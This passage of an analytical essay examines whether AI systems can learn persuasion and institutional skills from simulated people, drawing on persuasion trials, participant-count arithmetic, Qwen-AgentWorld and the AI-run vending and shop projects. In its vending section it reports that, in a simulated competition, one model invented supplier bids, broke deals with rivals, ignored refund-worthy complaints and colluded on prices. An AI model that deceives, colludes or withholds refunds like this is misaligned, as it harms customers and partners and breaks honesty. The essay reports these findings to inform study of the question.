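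Even with these doubts, o3's success with people weakens premise 4. A persuader can know which arguments tend to work without knowing what the person in front of it believes. The model still had some account of people, since it had learned from a large amount of text which arguments they accept, but that account may be cruder than the one the objection refers to.

The experiments also show that testing a persuader on a simplified simulated listener can be misleading. When persuaders could not see the target's knowledge and values, humans persuaded the bot far more often than o3 did, but o3 persuaded real people at least as often as humans did. A developer who used that version of the game with the bot to choose between them would have rejected o3, even though people found it convincing. A learner that practised on the bot would spend its time extracting information that people give freely.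 The simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study had the opposite fault of volunteering too much.

### Strong persuaders with no known practice on simulated people

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured real changes of opinion on a far larger scale. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI system by text, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes with those of people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated. The AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points. Randomly recruited people raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3.

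Debaters who came back after about eight hours of coaching reached 9.7. The coaching let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a professional canvasser.

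Speed and length seem to explain most of the difference in opinions. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. These correlations between groups don't prove that each extra claim persuades, but they fit the picture of o3 as a persuader that supplies many facts and asks few questions.

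The researchers used written instructions to steer the six commercial models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's main text describes these instructions but not how the developers had trained the models, so it is unclear whether any of them had practised persuasion on simulated people. The results are therefore not evidence that such practice works, or proof that a persuader can do without it.

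These results do make the objection less reassuring. If an instruction is enough to make a general-purpose model more persuasive than the experts, then models could gain that ability even if simulated practice were impossible. Practice might matter most where a system can't win by saying more. The AI limited to short, slow messages only tied with the best debaters, so it had the most to gain from choosing its words better. Many real conversations, such as phone calls, have similar limits.

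The conversations would also be unusually good material for a simulator. Because listeners were matched at random, no persuader could pick receptive ones, as the experienced caller did when she saved her reminders for past donors. The researchers also know how much each listener's position changed. They published 24 example transcripts, but a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the study, prevents them from sharing the rest. This is partly because the transcripts often contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their effect could help somebody train a persuasive model.

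### The experiment that is missing

A brief search found no study that trained a persuader on simulated people and then measured whether it changed real people's minds. Liu and colleagues, whose persuader earned rewards for changing a listener's beliefs, mention counselling and crisis negotiation as places where persuasion matters, but they tested it on language models. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) used GPT-4o to play people whom a program asked for a donation. Two annotators read 300 conversations each and rated how persuasive or how realistic they were, but these ratings don't show whether the program could persuade a real person to donate. The researchers had at first told GPT-4o to resist persuasion, but stopped because its replies became biased and repetitive.

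Several other studies cover part of the missing experiment. GDP-Zero talked to people about a donation, but it planned using ChatGPT's predictions and did no training. Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2 on imagined conversations and had twelve people try it, but its tasks were teaching and giving travel advice. The learner that practised Overcooked with simulated human players later played with real people, but it did not talk with them.

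Settling the matter would take an experiment with four groups of listeners, assigned at random. The first group would talk to a persuader trained on a social simulator, and the second to the same model before that training. Comparing the two would show whether the practice carried over to real people. The third group would talk to the simulator's own model acting as the persuader. If the trained persuader did better than that model, the content form of the objection would be wrong for this skill. The fourth group would talk to a model trained directly on the records used to build the simulator, which would test the data form. Existing methods would be sufficient, given enough participants.

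### How many people a check takes

How much the checking form of the objection matters depends on the size of the real trials it calls for. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they expect. On a bell curve, these two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. To tell a win rate p from an even 50%, a trial then needs about

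n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. With p = 0.58, roughly what Suh and colleagues found, n is about 300. For a difference of δ points between the average ratings of two groups, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

people, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings. If s is 25 points on a 100-point scale, which is an assumption, detecting a shift of 2 points takes about 2,450 people per group. The table adds some other cases, including two comparisons between the blood-donation caller's policies.

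| Difference to detect | Size of trial |
|---|---|
| A 58% win rate from an even one | 300 comparisons |
| Asking first (54% agree) from message B (42%) | 270 people per group |
| A shift of 5 points in opinion | 390 people per group |
| A shift of 2 points in opinion | 2,450 people per group |
| Message B (42% agree) from message C (40%) | 9,500 people per group |

Suh and colleagues trained each assistant on about 96,000 simulated conversations, in about 300 rounds of 320. The trial for a 2-point shift would take 4,900 conversations across both groups, about a twentieth as many. The 300 comparisons come to about 1 for every 320 practice conversations. Each participant made at least five choices, so 60 people could supply the comparisons, or somewhat more because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Suh and colleagues paid $10 to everyone who completed their study, or less than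 $3,000 for 283 people. A trial of this size would not be hard to hide among the many surveys on a recruitment website.

A check is small because it measures one finished policy, whereas training has to try out a huge number of messages to find that policy. So premise 6 can be true without supporting the conclusion that simulated practice takes as much real experience as learning without a simulator. The comparison is rough, because the figure of 96,000 is how much practice one algorithm used on a simulator, where conversations are easy to generate. A learner that needed a real person for every conversation might manage with far fewer. The simulator that helped also depended on 269,000 recorded conversations, which somebody had to collect from real people outside a trial.

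Small improvements take many conversations to confirm. The debaters held more than 1,000 conversations before their coaching and more than 1,000 after it. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so these were too few to establish that the coaching had helped. A developer who improves a persuader in many small steps would face the same uncertainty at each step. Twenty checks of 4,900 conversations each would take 98,000 real conversations, more than the number of simulated conversations used in all of the training.

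Asking people for their opinion before the conversation as well as after it reduces the number of people a trial needs. If the two ratings have a correlation of ρ, adjusting for the first multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.8, a trial to detect a 2-point shift needs about 880 people per group instead of 2,450.

No such adjustment helps detect rare failures. If 1 listener in 1,000 reacts very badly to a persuader, a trial with 300 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one. With 2,450 people the chance is 91%, but a single upset participant is easy to dismiss. An inexpensive trial can show that a policy works on average and still miss the kind of harm that Williams and colleagues produced, in which a chatbot treated most users well and manipulated a few.

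### Testing with a simulator the learner has never met

A developer can avoid some of these trials by testing a trained policy on a simulator it did not practise with. If the policy has only learned the quirks of its training simulator, its score should fall. Suh and colleagues ran this test with all their simulators and with one more that they kept for testing, which they had fine-tuned on later conversations between people and other versions of GPT. The table gives scores out of 100 from the language-model judges. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please.

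| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the simplest role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned simulator kept for testing | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-player would think the two trained assistants equally good. With the simulator that neither encountered in training, they score almost 10 points apart, and people also preferred the better one. A related comparison was between the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained with a role-player that opened with a real message. Their difference grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on, so a test of only one or two turns would have understated it.

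In the same table, however, the assistant trained with the role-player beat the untrained one by about 12 points even with the simulator kept for testing, while people were evenly divided between the two. This may be partly because the people were all working on writing tasks. The scores also came from the same kind of judging that had rewarded the assistant in training, so an assistant that had learned to score well under that judging would keep its advantage whoever played the user. And all the simulated users were versions of Qwen2.5-14B, so they may share mistakes that a different model would not make.

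Another check takes even less work because it needs no trained assistant. A builder can replay real conversations that the simulator has not seen, stop before each of the user's messages, and compare what the simulator writes with what the person wrote. Suh and colleagues tried nine such measures. Closeness in meaning, the spread of message lengths and knowing when to end the conversation each ranked the simulators in roughly the order of their usefulness in training. The role-players almost never ended a conversation. Average word length and the use of capitals did not match that order at all. The researchers measured usefulness by results on WildBench, not with people, and they warn against relying on any single measure. To answer the checking form of the objection without new trials, a defender would have to show that some such measure reliably predicts success with people, and nobody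 has yet done so for persuasion.

For now, these tests are more useful for rejecting policies than for approving them. A developer with ten candidate persuaders could reject those whose scores fall sharply with an unfamiliar simulator and test only the rest on real people. This could still reject a good persuader, as o3's 6% with the rational bot shows, so the unfamiliar simulator should at least have been trained on real conversations.

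### Checks that have to be repeated

A successful trial is evidence only about the version of the assistant that was tested. If training continues, the assistant moves towards conversations unlike those the simulator was trained on, and Suh and colleagues expect the simulator's replies to become less realistic just when training rewards the assistant for exploiting them. Their suggestions include starting each simulated conversation from some point in a real one and running it for only a few turns. They also suggest letting people use the improved assistant from time to time, retraining the simulator on what those people write, and then returning to simulated practice.

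Real trials would then both measure the current policy and supply real replies where the simulator gets them wrong. Five rounds with 1,000 people each would take 5,000 real conversations, only about a twentieth of the simulated practice in one training run. Each round would also record how people respond to the learner's tactics, including any that nobody has used before. The sceptic would be right that real people remain necessary, but most of the training could still happen in simulation.

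Some outcomes take too long to measure in frequent rounds of trials. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed up with its participants in September 2026, most of them about ten months after their conversations on policy. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

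A simulator that scores the listener's opinion at the end of a conversation doesn't reward the learner more for arguments whose effects last. Lasting effects are also much harder to check than immediate ones. With the same assumed standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the AI's lead of 5.6 points right after the conversation would take about 310 people per group. Detecting the 1.5-point lead that remained months later would take about 4,400 per group, all of whom would have to come back, and more computing power would not shorten the wait.

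## Institutions: hidden facts, many actors and few trials

Persuading a blood donor involves one person and one decision. If the blood service wants the town council to give it a building for a permanent donation centre, it has to deal with a planning office, a finance officer and a committee of nine, and it may wait two years for an answer. An AI system that could learn to get its way in firms, agencies and governments by practising on simulated ones would be more useful and more dangerous than one that was only good at persuading donors by telephone. But a simulation of a council has to model more than people's replies accurately.

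### Facts that no text contains

Lee's essay in Understanding AI imagines a Chinese government that wants an AI system to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan. The government could simulate the invasion on computers. Lee thinks no computer could simulate the millions of soldiers and civilians involved, and that even with faster computers, the simulation would have to start from the right facts. These include where Taiwan has deployed its troops, whether its allies have weapons that China doesn't know about, how good each side's morale is and whether the American public would want to intervene. An AI system can't deduce these facts from first principles. More text would not help much either, because governments keep some of them secret, and Americans may not know how they would react to an invasion until one happens.

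Small institutions have hidden facts too. The finance officer may have promised the building to a nursery, and only three people may know. A simulator could produce a lifelike finance officer who has made no such promise, and the learner would practise answering objections about cost that the real officer doesn't care about.

A learner can partly get around this by practising on many versions of the council, including some with a promise to a nursery, until it learns to find out which version it is dealing with. That works when asking is easy and people answer, but it would not work for the invasion, because the defenders would not answer and the attacker could not undo a wrong guess.

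But human planners lack the same facts, so an AI system that knew no more about Taiwanese morale than a general does might still plan better. Lee himself accepts that war games are useful and that AI might improve them.

### Nine members and one vote

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that simulating realistic councillors does not guarantee a realistic council. The result also depends on who acts when, who sees what and how the institution rewards or punishes what people do.

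Suppose each member of a nine-person committee has a 60% chance of privately favouring the donation centre, and a visit from the blood service raises the visited member's chance to 90%. The table gives the chance of a majority in favour for two such committees, one where members vote as they privately think and one where they all vote with the chair.

| Committee | No visit | Visit to the chair | Visit to another member |
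|---|---|---|---|
| Members vote as they think | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Members follow the chair | 60% | 90% | 60% |

Before any visit, every member of both committees votes yes 60% of the time. A simulator could therefore model each member correctly but still get the committee wrong. A learner that practised on the first committee would have no reason to prefer the chair, so it would visit the right person in the second committee only one time in nine.

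Li and Tao describe several ways simulations hide such assumptions. Many put a new announcement straight into every simulated person's instructions, although in real life many people may not have read it. Many also have their characters act in a fixed order, while real people act at different times and on partial information. A simulation that replaces a large population with a few hundred characters may also leave out a small group that would have set off a much larger reaction.

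They recommend that builders write these mechanisms down separately from the characters, change one at a time, and check whether the conclusion holds with different wordings and random starting points. Their paper is an argument and reports no new experiment. It also considers the opposing view that people simulated accurately enough would produce realistic groups by themselves. That view has some merit for a committee of nine, since a perfectly simulated councillor would follow the chair if the real one does. But the builder would have to know that this particular councillor follows the chair, which is another hidden fact.

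Small errors also build up when a request passes through several offices, as they do over the replies in a conversation. A simulator that slightly overestimates how likely each official is to cooperate can make a route through six offices look better than a direct appeal to the mayor, even if the appeal is more likely to succeed.

### Slow decisions and changing rules

In the earlier calculation, detecting the difference between success rates of 54% and 42% took 540 people. If 50 similar councils each make one such decision a year, collecting 540 decisions takes almost 11 years. During that time councillors lose elections and budgets change, so the later decisions may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

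Written rules can fill some of the gap, but institutions don't always apply them as written. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna, an AI system that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Somebody first had to remind Luna of the policy it had written, so that policy would have been a poor guide to how long a worker could keep arriving late. Human managers also forget rules, or enforce them only when someone complains.

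An institution may also change its rules because somebody has exploited them. If a firm finds a gap in the tax law, its first few returns may go through before the tax authority closes the gap. A simulator trained on last year's returns would still reward exploiting it. A builder could make the simulated authority learn as well, but would have to guess how quickly it should notice and whether it would punish the firm or just amend the form.

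### Decisions made on paper

The case for simulating institutions starts with how much they write down. Laws, forms, staff guidance, minutes and published decisions give a simulator much more to learn from than it would have for a private conversation. Many tasks also involve only one official. Someone who wants a refund or a building permit usually has to satisfy one clerk at a time, and doesn't need a model of the whole agency.

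Misleading records are also less of a problem when decisions are made on paper. The experienced blood-donation caller chose her message using information that the transcripts left out. A clerk who decides from a file has seen only what is in it, so a simulator trained on the complete file has the same information. The remaining risk is that the stated reason is not the real one, as when a clerk who distrusts an applicant rejects the form over a missing date.

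Trials are also easier to run in an office that handles many similar cases. An agency that handles 10,000 claims a year makes 540 decisions in under three weeks. In this respect, its claims are closer to phone calls than to an invasion of Taiwan, although all of them involve institutions. Applicants also often start at a website, and developers have already begun to simulate websites.

### Practising on simulated software

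In June 2026, the team behind the Qwen language models published a simulator that other models can practise on instead of real software. The model in training types a command or presses a button, and the simulator writes what would appear next. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers seven kinds of software: command lines, programming tools, web search, websites, Android phones, desktop computers and online services that a model can call directly.

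The researchers trained the simulator on more than 10 million records of interactions with real software. These came from machines they ran for the purpose, public logs and earlier work by their own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks step by step). They added texts on law, medicine, finance and other fields, because a simulated hospital system, for instance, has to contain believable medical information. Equivalent records of interactions would be much harder to collect from an institution such as a planning office, because its staff would not answer a million pointless letters, while a computer will run any number of pointless commands.

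In one experiment on office work such as scheduling, sorting email and managing files, researchers generated 4,000 simulated environments from a small number of real examples and trained an agent in them. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When an ordinary Qwen model was the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the gain depended on a simulator trained for that role.

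A second experiment used tasks that combine several online services. The researchers could add instructions on how the simulator should respond at each turn. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed in real software.

| Test | Before practice | After practice without the instructions | After practice with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

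Without the instructions, practice helped little on one test and slightly hurt performance on the other. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of grounding. They see state as the main bottleneck, meaning that the simulator needs a detailed account of the starting situation, such as what a database contains and who has permission to change it. This is Lee's problem of starting conditions in a much easier setting. The builders solved it by taking the hidden facts from runs in which other AI agents had completed similar tasks in real software, but nobody has a similar collection of successful invasions.

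The instructions also made practice harder, for example by causing errors and holding back partial results, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing the hidden facts. A sceptic would also ask how well the agent would have done if it had studied the successful runs directly, as the data form of the objection suggests.

The researchers had the simulator invent 1,000 fictional worlds, with false facts and web pages about them, and an agent practised web search there. After 60 rounds of training, its score on a test with the real web had risen from 34.0 to 50.3. Surprisingly, an agent that practised with a live search engine for the same number of rounds reached only 45.6. The simulated search results were designed to give only hints, so the first agent learned to open the pages, and its page requests rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. The second agent's requests fell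 to 1.5 because real search results often gave enough information.

Here, practice in an unrealistic simulator worked better than practice on the real thing, at least early in training. This supports the view that a simulator needs to be accurate only about what the skill depends on, because looking something up involves much the same steps in an invented world as in the real one.

All these are the developers' own tests, and they cover software rather than the people in an institution, who may favour their friends or remember that an applicant was rude last year. Practice of this kind could make an AI system much better at the forms and searches that institutional work involves, but not at dealing with the finance officer.

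### Simulated vending machines and real shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has run businesses both in simulation and in real life. They are very small, but they have suppliers, customers and sometimes staff. In the company's Vending-Bench simulation, a language model manages a vending machine for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version that includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

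The newest results, from summer 2026, come from a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email each other under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

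The first real shop was a small fridge with baskets in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in 2025 under the name Claudius. The shop lost money, and much of the trouble came from bargaining. Staff talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, then used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. They also got some goods free, including a tungsten cube. When somebody pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced it would end the codes, but was offering them again within days.

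Claudius made other mistakes without any pressure. It priced metal cubes below cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When it was offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

For the second phase, Andon Labs and Anthropic used newer models, improved the tools and made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering. They also gave it an AI chief executive. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The shop is also a small example of an institution adapting after people exploit it. Discounts fell by about 80%, so a customer who had practised on the first shop would have found the same approach much less effective. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the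 store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

Staff then tried other tricks. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a staff member had won the job of chief executive. Another proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both AI managers were ready to agree until somebody told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. A simulator's builder probably wouldn't think of that law, but it is on the public record, and the models may well have read about it. If so, they lacked practice in using what they knew, which a simulator could provide.

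Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the machine in their newsroom into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism reports that the machine started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the project then grew into AI-run stores and cafes. Luna manages one of them, Andon Market, which opened in April 2026 with a $100,000 budget and rent of $7,500 a month. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Spider's Web's Polish report *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of an early account, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, and was still losing money fast at the time of the visit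 that Slashdot reported in September.

| Business | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated competition | Claude Opus 5 | Average final balance of $11,182 after a year |
| Office shop, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A loss over about a month |
| Office shops, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in spring 2026 | About $13,000 lost early on, and still losing money in September |

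Bargaining and deception explain much of what went wrong at Anthropic and the newspaper, but less of it at Andon Market. Luna ordered too many candles, and its mistakes with the staff schedule closed the shop for several days. It also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale.

This comparison is not controlled, so it doesn't show that models do well with simulated people and badly with real ones. The rows use different models, and the best simulated result came from a newer model than any known to have run the shops. The businesses differ too, since a vending machine doesn't pay rent on a fashionable street. Many of the customers at Anthropic and the newspaper were trying to fool the machine for fun, which is more hostile than ordinary trade. Tools and instructions changed along with the models, and Andon Market's founders said in KTVU's *New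 store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that they would keep switching to better models. The first office shop was also partly simulated, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

Above all, Anthropic did not train Claudius specially as a shopkeeper, in Vending-Bench or anywhere else. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about whether a simulated score predicts a real one, but little about whether practice in simulation improves performance in a real shop. A fair test would run the same model with the same tools in the simulated and the real shop, before and after practice in the simulation. Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far", which is partly why it set up the real shop.

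### How much an AI system can learn before it starts work

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagreed about this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk in April 2025. It starts from a claim in Narayanan's paper *AI as Normal Technology* that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A system needs to meet real conditions to find the failures it can learn from, which takes time, and people may not want to be the ones it learns on. Narayanan thinks AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases without special code for each, but that they will often have to do so inside real organisations. He adds that the consequences of mistakes matter as well as the supply of data. A research assistant that only writes a report can be useful despite its errors, while a shopping agent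 may spend its user's money by mistake.

Cotra thinks practice in games, programming and simulated environments might replace most of that experience. As an illustration, she suggests that 10 million attempts at various video games might cut the number of real cases needed to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. She worries that companies will develop very flexible systems almost entirely through simulated environments and internal use, then deploy them in the outside world before people have had weaker versions to prepare them.

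Even if her figure is right, the time needed to collect that many real cases depends on the institution. The agency with 10,000 claims a year could supply them in a year, but the 50 councils would need 200 years. Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for routine dealings with large organisations. For rare decisions, simulated practice would have to reduce the need for real experience much further, or the system would have to learn from cases of a different kind.

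They agree on much of the evidence that would settle the question. Narayanan says that a truly convincing simulation, or strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, would count against his view. He would be most persuaded by an AI system that learned a real skill entirely or mostly in the laboratory, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint by talking to the client. *Qwen-AgentWorld* provides partial evidence of this for searching the web and using office software, but its agents didn't have to get the facts out of a client. The shops support Narayanan only weakly, because their managers hadn't had any special practice that could transfer.

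Narayanan also doubts that running a company successfully is a fixed skill an AI system could have, because success means doing better than rivals, who can use the same AI. Cotra accepts that the standard moves, but thinks people may have to leave most business decisions to AI to compete. Because the standard moves, a simulator's competitors go out of date. A model that had learned to beat GPT-5.6 Sol at selling snacks would need new competitors to practice against once the rival machine switched to a better model.
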